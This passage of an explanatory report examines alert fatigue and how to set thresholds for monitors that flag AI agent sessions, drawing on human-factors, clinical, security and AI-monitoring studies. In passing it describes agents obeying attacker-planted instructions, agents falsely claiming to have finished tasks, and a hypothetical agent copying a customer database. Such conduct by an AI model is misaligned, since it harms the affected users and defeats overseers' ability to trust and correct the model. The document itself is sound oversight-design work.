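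The effect can appear even when people get no feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but they told people how common the targets would be. This matters for the company because alert reviewers rarely learn whether they closed an alert correctly, yet they know from their colleagues and their own experience that almost every alert is routine. That knowledge may be enough to make them stricter about calling an alert critical.

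### When people widen the category

In some tasks, rarity moves the criterion in the opposite direction, and people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became less common, people started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

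According to Caruso and colleagues, later experiments on tasks like this found that people widened the category when they received no feedback and became stricter when they did. One possible reason is that people who keep answering "no" without learning whether they are right begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for. The widening is less reliable in practical tasks. It was weak in a study of skin lesions, and when people looked for road hazards, withholding feedback removed the usual strictness but did not lead them to widen the category.

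Reviewing alerts has something in common with both kinds of task. Deciding whether an agent's action was serious enough to be critical is like judging whether a proposal is unethical. With little feedback, a reviewer who has seen no critical alert for a month might start to escalate alerts about agents that opened a restricted file with permission. Looking for one bad step in a long session is more like visual search, where the usual error is to miss the target. The same reviewer could therefore escalate too many minor alerts and still overlook a critical event in a transcript.

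### Time on watch

Rarity causes misses even in someone who has just started work, so tiredness and boredom don't explain all of them. The decline in detection during a watch is a separate effect, called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth (1948) studied it for the British air force because radar operators seemed to miss more as a watch went on. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. In a two-hour watch, they detected fewer of the double jumps after the first half hour.

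In a task like Mackworth's, the signal appears only briefly, so a short lapse of attention is enough to miss it. Wolfe points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. An alert does too. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic.

Suppose reviewers start at nine and the mix of alerts stays the same all day. If only the low-prevalence effect is at work, they will miss about the same share of critical alerts at half past nine as at four o'clock. A run of alerts that includes more critical ones should help, but a break will not. If there is also a vigilance decrement, they will do best at the start, get worse within the first hour, and recover after a rest. Concept change would appear as a gradual rise, over a longer period, in the number of minor alerts that reviewers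 escalate.

An auditor could rarely tell from real alerts which of these was happening. If four people share the company's 400 reviews, each of them opens a critical alert about once every three weeks. To compare the morning with the afternoon, the auditor would need years of recorded misses or seeded tests spread across the shift.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how many rare targets they find. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A company would be unlikely to notice such a difference between two of its own reviewers, because they see so few critical alerts.

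### Rare attacks in email

The task in Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018) was closer to alert review, because participants read messages instead of searching images. They did simulated office work with 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the airport game. Three attacks are too few to measure any one person's miss rate, so the result depends on group averages.

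As automatic filters stop more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them, an effect Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". A monitor that stops the most obvious critical sessions by itself could have this effect on the company's reviewers, who would see only the few less obvious ones. Reducing false alarms has the opposite effect, because critical sessions then make up a larger share of what reviewers see.

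None of these experiments had people read transcripts of AI agents, so any miss rate for the company's reviewers is a guess. If they missed 30% of the critical alerts they opened, as the radiologists did, they would recognise about one critical session a week. If they missed 73%, as the players did with the rarest items, they would recognise one every two or three weeks. Both rates are much higher than the ideal reviewer's one in twenty weeks. Much of the difference may come from how easy the targets are to tell apart from everything else. The ideal reviewer would miss only about 37% of the critical alerts if d′ were 3.7, as in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, instead of 2.

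## How frequent false and routine alerts change people's response

In the search experiments, people had to examine every case and give an answer. Someone who receives an alert can act on it at once, check it first, leave it for later or ignore it, and their choice depends partly on how earlier alerts turned out.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, or don't respond at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and often cite Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work on it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but responded slowly when only 25% were.

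*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected the alarm to be true, which is called probability matching. For example, if one alarm in four was true, they answered about one in four. The other 10% answered either every alarm or none.

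Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25% of alarms are true. Someone who matches answers a random quarter of them and is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, while answering every alarm would catch all the true ones. Which of these two is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with an unnecessary response. If a miss does nine times as much harm, answering every alarm is better whenever more than 10% of them are true. The person in this example should therefore answer every alarm, but matching leads them to ignore three-quarters of the true ones.

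At the invented company, precision is only 0.36%. If its staff looked at 400 alerts a week, decided from the title alone whether to stop the agent, and matched their rate of stopping to the precision, they would stop one or two sessions a week. They would stop a critical session about once every 3.7 years.

Real reviewers can check an alert by opening the session log, which should help a great deal. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a total of 256 people did a quality-control task with an alarm system alongside one or two other tasks. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In the first experiment, people could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people used one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, people could check each alarm against the underlying data, though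 this took time from another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. The effect stayed small when checking was made more laborious, but the added workload of another task changed the result.

This is encouraging for the company if reviewers have time to check alerts. However, even the least precise alarm in these experiments had about 28 times the precision of the company's monitor, so the experiments can't show whether people would keep checking when only 0.36% of alerts are correct.

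### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when it sounds, and reliance is neither acting nor checking for oneself when it is silent. For example, a reviewer who closes alerts unread shows low compliance, and a team that never looks at unflagged sessions shows high reliance.

Meyer argued that false alarms lower compliance, making people less willing to act on the next alarm, and that misses lower reliance. People who know that the system overlooks events start to watch the raw data themselves, which takes time from their other work.

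According to Manzey and colleagues, Dixon and Wickens (2006) found support for this separation, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. The drop in reliance is hard to justify statistically. A monitor that raises many false alarms because its threshold is low should also miss fewer events, so people have more reason to trust it when it is silent. If they lose trust in the whole system anyway, they spend time checking during quiet periods as well as dealing with the false alarms.

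At the company, about 995,000 sessions a week raise no alert, and two of those are critical. People are therefore almost always right to treat a session without an alert as non-critical, and nobody finds the two exceptions because nobody reads unflagged sessions. These misses can't reduce people's reliance on the monitor until someone learns about them. Reviewers do see thousands of false alerts, however, and may press for fewer alerts without similar experience of what the monitor misses.

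### Overridden alerts in medicine

Medical software warns clinicians about drug interactions and allergies, and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Clinicians override (dismiss without following) between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to a 2006 review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Ancker's group tested two possible explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many uninformative alerts, during such complex work, that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to an alert makes people respond to it less.

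One study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results for reminders mostly supported the overload explanation. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. At that rate, acceptance would be about a third lower for a clinician with 45% repeats than for one with 25%. The number of patients or visits made no reliable difference, so a busy schedule alone did not explain the overrides.

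Ancker and colleagues tested whether repeated alerts desensitise clinicians by tracking how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders. Desensitisation should make acceptance peak early and then decline, but only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern. The researchers thought that patients who came later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, however, and another study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

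The evidence for overload is also questionable. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so the results do not show that any one clinician accepted fewer reminders after receiving more. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, possibly because their patients took more drugs and had more complicated illnesses. Other studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

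After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. Some overrides are correct, though, and a doctor with a good reason to refuse a test in March may well have the same reason in June. The researchers did not know which overrides were justified, so they could not say whether the lower acceptance harmed anyone. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them.

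Ancker and colleagues mention one small study in which experts judged whether overrides were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is closer to what the company needs to know because it concerns mistaken dismissals rather than all dismissals.

An override rate can fall without people paying more attention to alerts. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant drug alerts. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but removing the alerts could have lowered the rate by itself. If pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. To measure a change in attention, the hospital would have to compare responses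 to the alerts that it kept.

Some staff respond to frequent alarms by turning them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that hospital patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

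### How security analysts treat different alerts

The evidence from security operations is weaker because most of it comes from analysts' accounts of their own work. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners before their interviews. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

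One analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false positives added, "we still have to look at them." The remark describes a tedious job, but it isn't evidence that the analyst had stopped responding. In centres that monitor other companies' networks, some analysts instead passed on many alarms to be safe. An engineer said that most analysts there were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. Reporting so many protects the analyst from blame for a missed alert but gives the customer a queue of mostly routine ones.

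Analysts' trust depended on more than how often an alarm was right. Alarms from some tools came with only a generic sentence, and the detection logic was secret. One analyst said he could not respect an alarm that came without a reason. Analysts thought more highly of alarms from rules they had written for their own network, particularly rules that combined several sources of evidence. Two alerts with the same precision might therefore get different responses if only one includes a reason.

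The difference between a false alert and a benign trigger probably matters too. An analyst who sees benign triggers, such as the alerts about outdated Java, learns that one kind of alert is unimportant on this network but has no reason to doubt the tool's other alerts. When a tool reports an attack that never happened and gives no explanation, the analyst has more reason to distrust everything it reports. The term "false positive" is used for both kinds of alert, which may also explain why analysts in an earlier interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues, did not consider false positives a serious problem.

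None of this measures how people's response changes. Five of the seven centres were in Britain, and the researchers reached the analysts through senior managers. They did not compare the analysts' accounts with records of which alerts people opened.

### Permission requests from AI agents

For AI agents, the best evidence comes from permission requests, a different kind of alert. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user before they run a command or change a file, and approving the request is much like judging an alert routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

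Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex. Users are more critical of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, and reject 39% of them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 1% of requests were dangerous, an attentive user who refused all of them and nothing else would approve 99% of requests, while a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. The comparison with plans isn't a fair test either, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with. For example, a developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library.

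Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people approve a command that they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

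The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so fatigue within the session can explain only a minority of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

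This last possibility makes the miss rate hard to apply to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, the experiment is much more informative than the 97% approval rate, because it measured people's response to commands known to be dangerous.

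Many users avoid the requests altogether. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command to run without asking, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The 97% therefore describes only the requests that people still received.

Unlike an alert in a reviewer's queue, a permission request stops the agent until the user answers, so approving it is the quickest way to get on with the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user has to both get a task done and supervise the agent doing it. They argue that extended use of agents also weakens the skills that supervision requires, although their evidence comes largely from users' own reports and from research on other kinds of automation. The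 company's reviewers only supervise, and they don't get a finished piece of code by closing an alert. They may be less tempted to approve everything, but they will have a similar incentive if managers reward them for the number of alerts they close.

### What "alert fatigue" covers

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many that needed no action. The decline can have several causes, not only the tiredness that the name suggests, and people also use the term when no decline has occurred.

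Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue exists when at least one of three measures exceeds what a security centre can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, or the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Under this definition, the invented company has severe alert fatigue from its first day. Its staff have time for only 400 alerts, so they leave 92% unread even if they examine those 400 perfectly. Neither rest nor a more noticeable alarm would help them.

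Ignoring alerts can also be a sensible decision. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician whose cybersecurity display mixes signs of an attack with warnings about old printer software. Some warnings result from how the system was installed and will never clear. The technician can reasonably conclude that the display is mostly noise, but that conclusion becomes disastrous when one of the alerts is real. This is a design scenario, and Conklin's group did not measure how technicians respond.

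Whether it makes sense to ignore an alert depends on what checking it costs and what harm that could prevent. Suppose opening an alert takes $15 of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the critical ones. At a precision of 0.36%, the company pays for 279 checks, or about $4,200, for each critical alert opened, and about $6,000 for each one recognised. If a copied customer database would cost the company more than that, ignoring the queue is a bad decision for it. Ignoring the queue may still suit a reviewer, who saves the time and will probably never learn about the miss. Ignoring alerts about outdated Java could be the right decision for both, because checking them almost never prevents any harm.

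A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, had stopped depending on the hospital's alerts because they were not effective, and said "there's no fatigue involved there". An auditor who looked only at response rates might count this person among the most fatigued. A high override rate can also result from careful thinking, as when a doctor considers each alert and correctly rejects it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, nevertheless defines alert fatigue as a single construct that combines high override rates with a shift from careful to automatic thinking.

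The possible causes call for different remedies, so a company should try to tell them apart:

| Why people don't respond | What would be evidence for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| They have learned that the alerts are rarely right | They respond more to kinds of alert with higher precision | Fewer false alerts, or a quick way to check them |
| They have too little time | Response falls on busy days and recovers on quiet ones | Fewer alerts, or more reviewers |
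| Repetition has dulled their attention | Response to a new alert starts high and falls, although its precision stays the same | Retiring old alerts or changing how they look |
| They correctly judge the alerts unimportant | They still respond to critical alerts placed among the routine ones | Removing the unimportant alerts |

Several of these effects can occur at once, and each can make another worse. Reviewers who are short of time check fewer alerts and judge the rest by title. In Manzey's experiments, the cry-wolf effect was strongest when people couldn't check the alerts. The low-prevalence effect can cause further misses among the alerts reviewers do open.

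Figures on alert fatigue often come from companies that sell a remedy. Conklin and colleagues cite a daily alert count, the share of alerts that teams can't deal with and a false-positive rate, all from a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes it as a survey of hundreds of cybersecurity professionals. Such a survey records what people believe about their alerts, and some respondents may count benign triggers as false positives. Security Magazine reports another industry survey, which asked whether alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. The answers can't show that it did, or that all respondents meant the same thing by "alert fatigue".

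An average from such surveys would be of little use to a particular company. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one practitioner said that 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200. A company can get a better figure by having two people independently classify a random sample of its own alerts as wrong, correct but unimportant, or needing action.

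## Setting alert thresholds

The best threshold for a monitor depends partly on what staff can do with the alerts it raises. A designer can set a threshold in six steps: estimate the prevalence of critical cases, estimate the harm from a miss and the effort of a review, measure the monitor's ROC curve at very low false-alarm rates, choose a rule for picking a point on the curve, check whether staff can review the resulting queue, and revise the threshold as conditions change.

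### Estimating prevalence and pricing errors

The company can't learn how common critical sessions are by reading a random sample, because even a sample of 10,000 sessions would include a critical one less than a fifth of the time. It has to rely on past incidents, near misses and later investigations, from which it might estimate anywhere from 5 to 80 critical sessions a week. It should use that whole range in its calculations.

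Suppose a miss costs $500,000 on average and a review costs $50. The review costs more than the $15 used earlier for opening an alert because it also takes up the time of the engineer who was using the agent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a version of the ideal observer's formula that uses the difference in cost between a miss and a hit. The cost of a miss should therefore include only the harm that a prompt response would have prevented. If an agent has already copied half the customer database before a reviewer can stop it, catching the session protects only the other half.

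### Measuring very low false-alarm rates

The designer also needs to know the monitor's detection rate at the strict thresholds it will use, which the area under the ROC curve predicts poorly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker. One monitor had an area under the curve of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. Each case combined ten attempts at one task, so these rates don't apply to single runs, and the 38 positive cases fell short of the planned minimum of 40.

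A threshold that meets a false-alarm target on sample data can, by chance, have a true rate above the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets from two bell curves whose means were two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2). For each set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept observed false alarms at or below 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had a true rate below 5%. They propose choosing a somewhat stricter threshold, so that the true rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target. Developers have to set this threshold from harmless cases that they did not use to train the monitor.

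Gao calculates that this method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% target. One of the benchmarks had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it. The company's earlier target of 0.016% needs at least the roughly 18,500 harmless sessions already calculated. With only that minimum, the only safe threshold is above every harmless score. On the bell-curve model, that threshold would typically catch 9 of the 20 critical sessions, although the monitor could catch 12 at a true rate of 0.016%.

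More data reduces this loss. At a false alarm rate of 0.016%, a tester would expect 100 false alarms in 625,000 harmless sessions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The safe threshold would then catch nearly 12 critical sessions. With only 62,500 sessions and ten false alarms, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the estimate.

The company runs 625,000 sessions in less than five days, and almost all of them are harmless. To estimate the false-alarm rate, reviewers need to read only the hundred or so sessions that score above the threshold. The main difficulty is that sessions may not be independent. If one customer's nightly backup causes 60 of the 100 false alarms, the estimate is much less certain than it would be if all 100 were independent.

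Scores must also be fine-grained enough for a threshold to separate the sessions. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that warn when an agent's run is likely to fail. At a target of 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 monitoring runs raised no alert on any test case. The monitors sorted behaviour into only a few risk levels, and successful agent runs reached the highest level so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the target. A language model that scores sessions out of 100 could have the same problem. If it gives 3,000 sessions a score of 95 and none a higher one, any threshold will produce either no alerts or at least 3,000.

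### Cost, Neyman-Pearson and capacity rules

Once the company knows the curve, it can choose a point on it in several ways. One is the cost rule, which flags a session whenever the expected harm of ignoring it exceeds the cost of reviewing it. A review costs $50 and a missed critical session costs $500,000, so the rule flags any session whose probability of being critical is above $50 ÷ $500,000, or 0.01%. Before any evidence is considered, that probability is 0.002%, so the evidence has to be more than five times as likely in a critical session as in a routine one. At this threshold, the monitor would raise about 9,500 alerts a week and catch 93% of critical sessions.

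The Neyman-Pearson rule sets a maximum false-alarm rate and catches as many critical sessions as possible within it. The rule doesn't require weighing the harm of a missed session against the harm of a false alert, but someone has to choose the maximum. With a maximum of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alerts a week and catch 15.6 of the 20 critical sessions.

The capacity rule sets the threshold according to the number of alerts that staff can review. The company reviews the 400 highest-scoring sessions each week, which include about 14 of the 20 critical ones.

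| Rule | Alerts a week | Critical sessions flagged | Precision | Critical alerts opened if staff read up to 400 in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | 5,018 | 18.0 | 0.36% | 1.4 |
| Cost rule | 9,510 | 18.7 | 0.20% | 0.8 |
| Neyman-Pearson, 0.1% maximum | 1,016 | 15.6 | 1.5% | 6.1 |
| Neyman-Pearson, 0.016% maximum | 172 | 12.0 | 7.0% | 12.0 |
| Capacity rule | 400 | 13.8 | 3.4% | 13.8 |

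These figures rest on the bell-curve model, which is least reliable this far out in the tails.

The cost rule depends most on guesses. It would produce about 3,400 alerts if 5 sessions a week were critical and about 23,500 if 80 were. With 20 critical sessions, lowering the assumed cost of a miss from $500,000 to $50,000 would reduce the queue to about 1,600 alerts, while raising it to $5 million would increase the queue to about 40,000. The thresholds under the other two rules don't depend on costs and hardly depend on prevalence, but the company still needs to estimate prevalence to predict how many of its alerts will be critical.

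### When staff can read only 400 alerts

The cost rule has the highest detection rate in the table but leads staff to open the fewest critical alerts. It treats each session separately, as if another review were always available for $50. With 9,510 alerts and time for only 400, staff would leave about 96% of the queue unread, including nearly all the critical alerts.

Reading only the 400 highest-scoring alerts in that queue would give the same result as the capacity rule, so the lower threshold would do no harm, but the other 9,100 alerts would not help.

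When every reviewer is busy, reading one alert means leaving another unread. The lowest-scoring session among the top 400 has about a 0.5% chance of being critical, so reading it prevents about $2,500 of expected harm. Reading a session that only just meets the cost rule's threshold instead would prevent about $50, leaving the company with about $2,450 more in expected harm.

The cost rule is more useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ. If the company could review 800 alerts a week, the top 800 would include about 1.3 more critical sessions than the top 400. The extra reviews would cost $20,000 and could prevent about $670,000 of harm. At these prices, hiring the extra reviewers would be worth it even if they recognised only half of the additional critical sessions.

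Security teams can also inspect only a limited number of alerts. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, divide that number by the number of events to get the share of events to flag. For the company, this is 400 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.04%. They tested the method on simulated network traffic, using nearly 2,500 detectors that together produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. To get at most one alert a minute on average, they flagged events that the detectors' statistical models rated among the rarest 0.02%, which produced 0.64 alerts a minute. Two common rules of thumb produced far more: flagging the rarest 0.3% gave about 14 alerts a minute, and flagging the rarest 2% gave about 50.

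The smaller queue included fewer of the attack records. The detectors flagged 7.6% of them at the 0.3% setting but only 0.4% at the setting based on capacity. An attack can leave thousands of records, so a team may still notice it from a few alerts. But a critical agent session may produce only one alert, and a team that missed it would miss the event.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) applied the capacity rule to agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a task. If a simple text classifier chose the 10% of runs to review, reviewers would see 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% if the best language-model judge chose them. Half the runs the classifier selected contained no false claim. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained one, so the company's precision would be far lower even with an equally good monitor.

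A company that reviews sessions at the end of the week can take exactly the top 400. If it needs alerts in real time, it has to fix a threshold in advance and accept that some weeks will bring more than 400 alerts. The fixed threshold has an advantage in weeks with unusually many critical sessions. If 60 sessions were critical instead of 20, it would raise about 28 extra alerts, whereas a strict limit of 400 would leave some of the critical sessions out of the queue.

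### The best threshold for a monitor and a reviewer together

How well people review alerts depends on how many they receive, which the capacity rule has not so far taken into account. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated alarm and its human operator as two detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. They showed that the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. The combined result depended strongly on how the operator responded to the alarm, so they recommended considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

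Suppose the company's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of 400 alerts and recognise 70% of the critical ones. They would find 9.7 critical sessions a week. With a stricter threshold that produced 200 alerts, they could spend 30 minutes on each and might recognise 85%, finding 10.5 of the 12.4 critical sessions the monitor flagged. With 800 alerts and 7.5 minutes for each, they might recognise 45% and find 6.8 of the 15.1 flagged. Reviewers would therefore find the most critical sessions with 200 alerts, even though the monitor would flag the most with 800. These recognition rates are invented, and other rates could favour 400 alerts or more, so the company would have to measure its own.

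Meyer and Kuchar's calculations suggest that a reviewer may add little to a monitor. In their model, a person sees some evidence about every event as well as the alarm's yes-or-no output. An alarm with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 can reach only 2.06 together. If both have a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3, or 1.4 if the person sees the alarm's full score, which is a reason to show reviewers the score. If the person gives the alarm too much or too little weight, the pair can do worse than the better of the two alone. The company's reviewers differ from the person in the model because they see only flagged sessions but can investigate each one in depth.

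People also tend to adjust their own criterion less than the prevalence and the costs of errors call for. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments that show this tendency, known as "sluggish beta". A company can set its monitor's threshold exactly, but telling reviewers that a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a review probably won't make them adjust their criterion enough.

Some evidence favours a lower threshold. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, an alarm with four false alerts for every miss led to better results than one with equal numbers of each. The pilots trusted the alerts less, but they judged conflicts with other aircraft more accurately and performed better on a simultaneous steering task. This contrasts with Sorkin and Woods's finding, cited in the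 paper, that an alarm and a person might do better than the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. However, more than half the aircraft in the pilot experiments were on a conflicting course, and about 72% of the alerts were correct even with the lower threshold. The company's staff would face a far higher proportion of false alerts.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as alerts accumulate. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The system automatically allowed actions that scored below a threshold and escalated the others to the reviewer.

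Turan first applied a rule that counted allowing an action the system should have blocked as 50 times as bad as escalating a safe one. The best policy under this rule was to escalate almost everything, because the scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough. That policy assumes a reviewer who never makes mistakes.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity. Each later review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%, and the formula doesn't account for rest. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance falls to 50% after 50 reviews.

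| Reviewer's capacity | Share escalated when least harm gets through | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse because safe actions used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. Escalating too little was also harmful because the system allowed more dangerous actions without review.

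No human reviewer took part. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it can't show that real reviewers behave this way or that 64% to 72% is a good target. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, which is far from a normal mix. The labels were also debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the majority agreed with Turan's labels on 74% of the actions. The simulation does show how a company could choose a threshold using a fatigue curve measured from its own staff.

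### Extreme-value thresholds

A company with less data than this one may have too few high scores to place a strict threshold by counting. Among 10,000 sessions, only four lie in the top 0.04%. With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the company can estimate the threshold from a larger group of high scores. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory with the example of the Dutch sea defences. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, statisticians had to work out how high to build dikes so that waves would almost never pass over them. The theory makes this possible because, under fairly weak conditions, the tails of very different distributions have nearly the same mathematical form.

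Siffer and colleagues choose an initial threshold t that about 2% of scores exceed. They record how far each of those scores lies above t and fit a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to these amounts. The fitted curve has a scale σ and a shape γ. For n sessions, of which N exceed t, the final threshold that a share q of sessions should exceed is:

threshold = t + (σ ÷ γ) × ((q × n ÷ N)^(−γ) − 1)

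Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions score above 72, and the fit gives σ = 6.8 and γ = −0.25. Because γ is negative, the scores have an upper limit, which is about 99. A threshold of 80 would flag 0.5% of sessions, and a threshold of 89 would flag 0.04%. The session in which the coding agent copied the customer database scored 87, so it would not raise an alert at the higher threshold. The company would miss roughly four critical sessions a week, including this one, in exchange for a queue its staff can read.

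Siffer and colleagues tested their method on network traffic by measuring the share of connection requests in each 50-millisecond period, because attackers who scan a network send many such requests. With q set to 0.01%, the method found 86% of malicious traffic flows with a false-alarm rate below 4%. The false-alarm rate could be far above q because q applied to time periods, while the researchers flagged every flow in a suspicious period and counted errors by flow.

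*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) cautions that its target q is "not a guaranteed false-positive rate", and fits the curve only when at least 30 scores exceed the initial threshold. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that a high initial threshold leaves too few scores for a stable estimate, while a low one includes scores that don't belong to the tail.

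The method also assumes that the highest scores continue the pattern of those just below them. If a rare but harmless backup job scores 95 because it looks like data theft, a curve fitted to a sample without that job will underestimate the false alarms. Since the method uses only the overall distribution of scores, it can't estimate how many critical sessions the threshold will catch.

### Drift and revision

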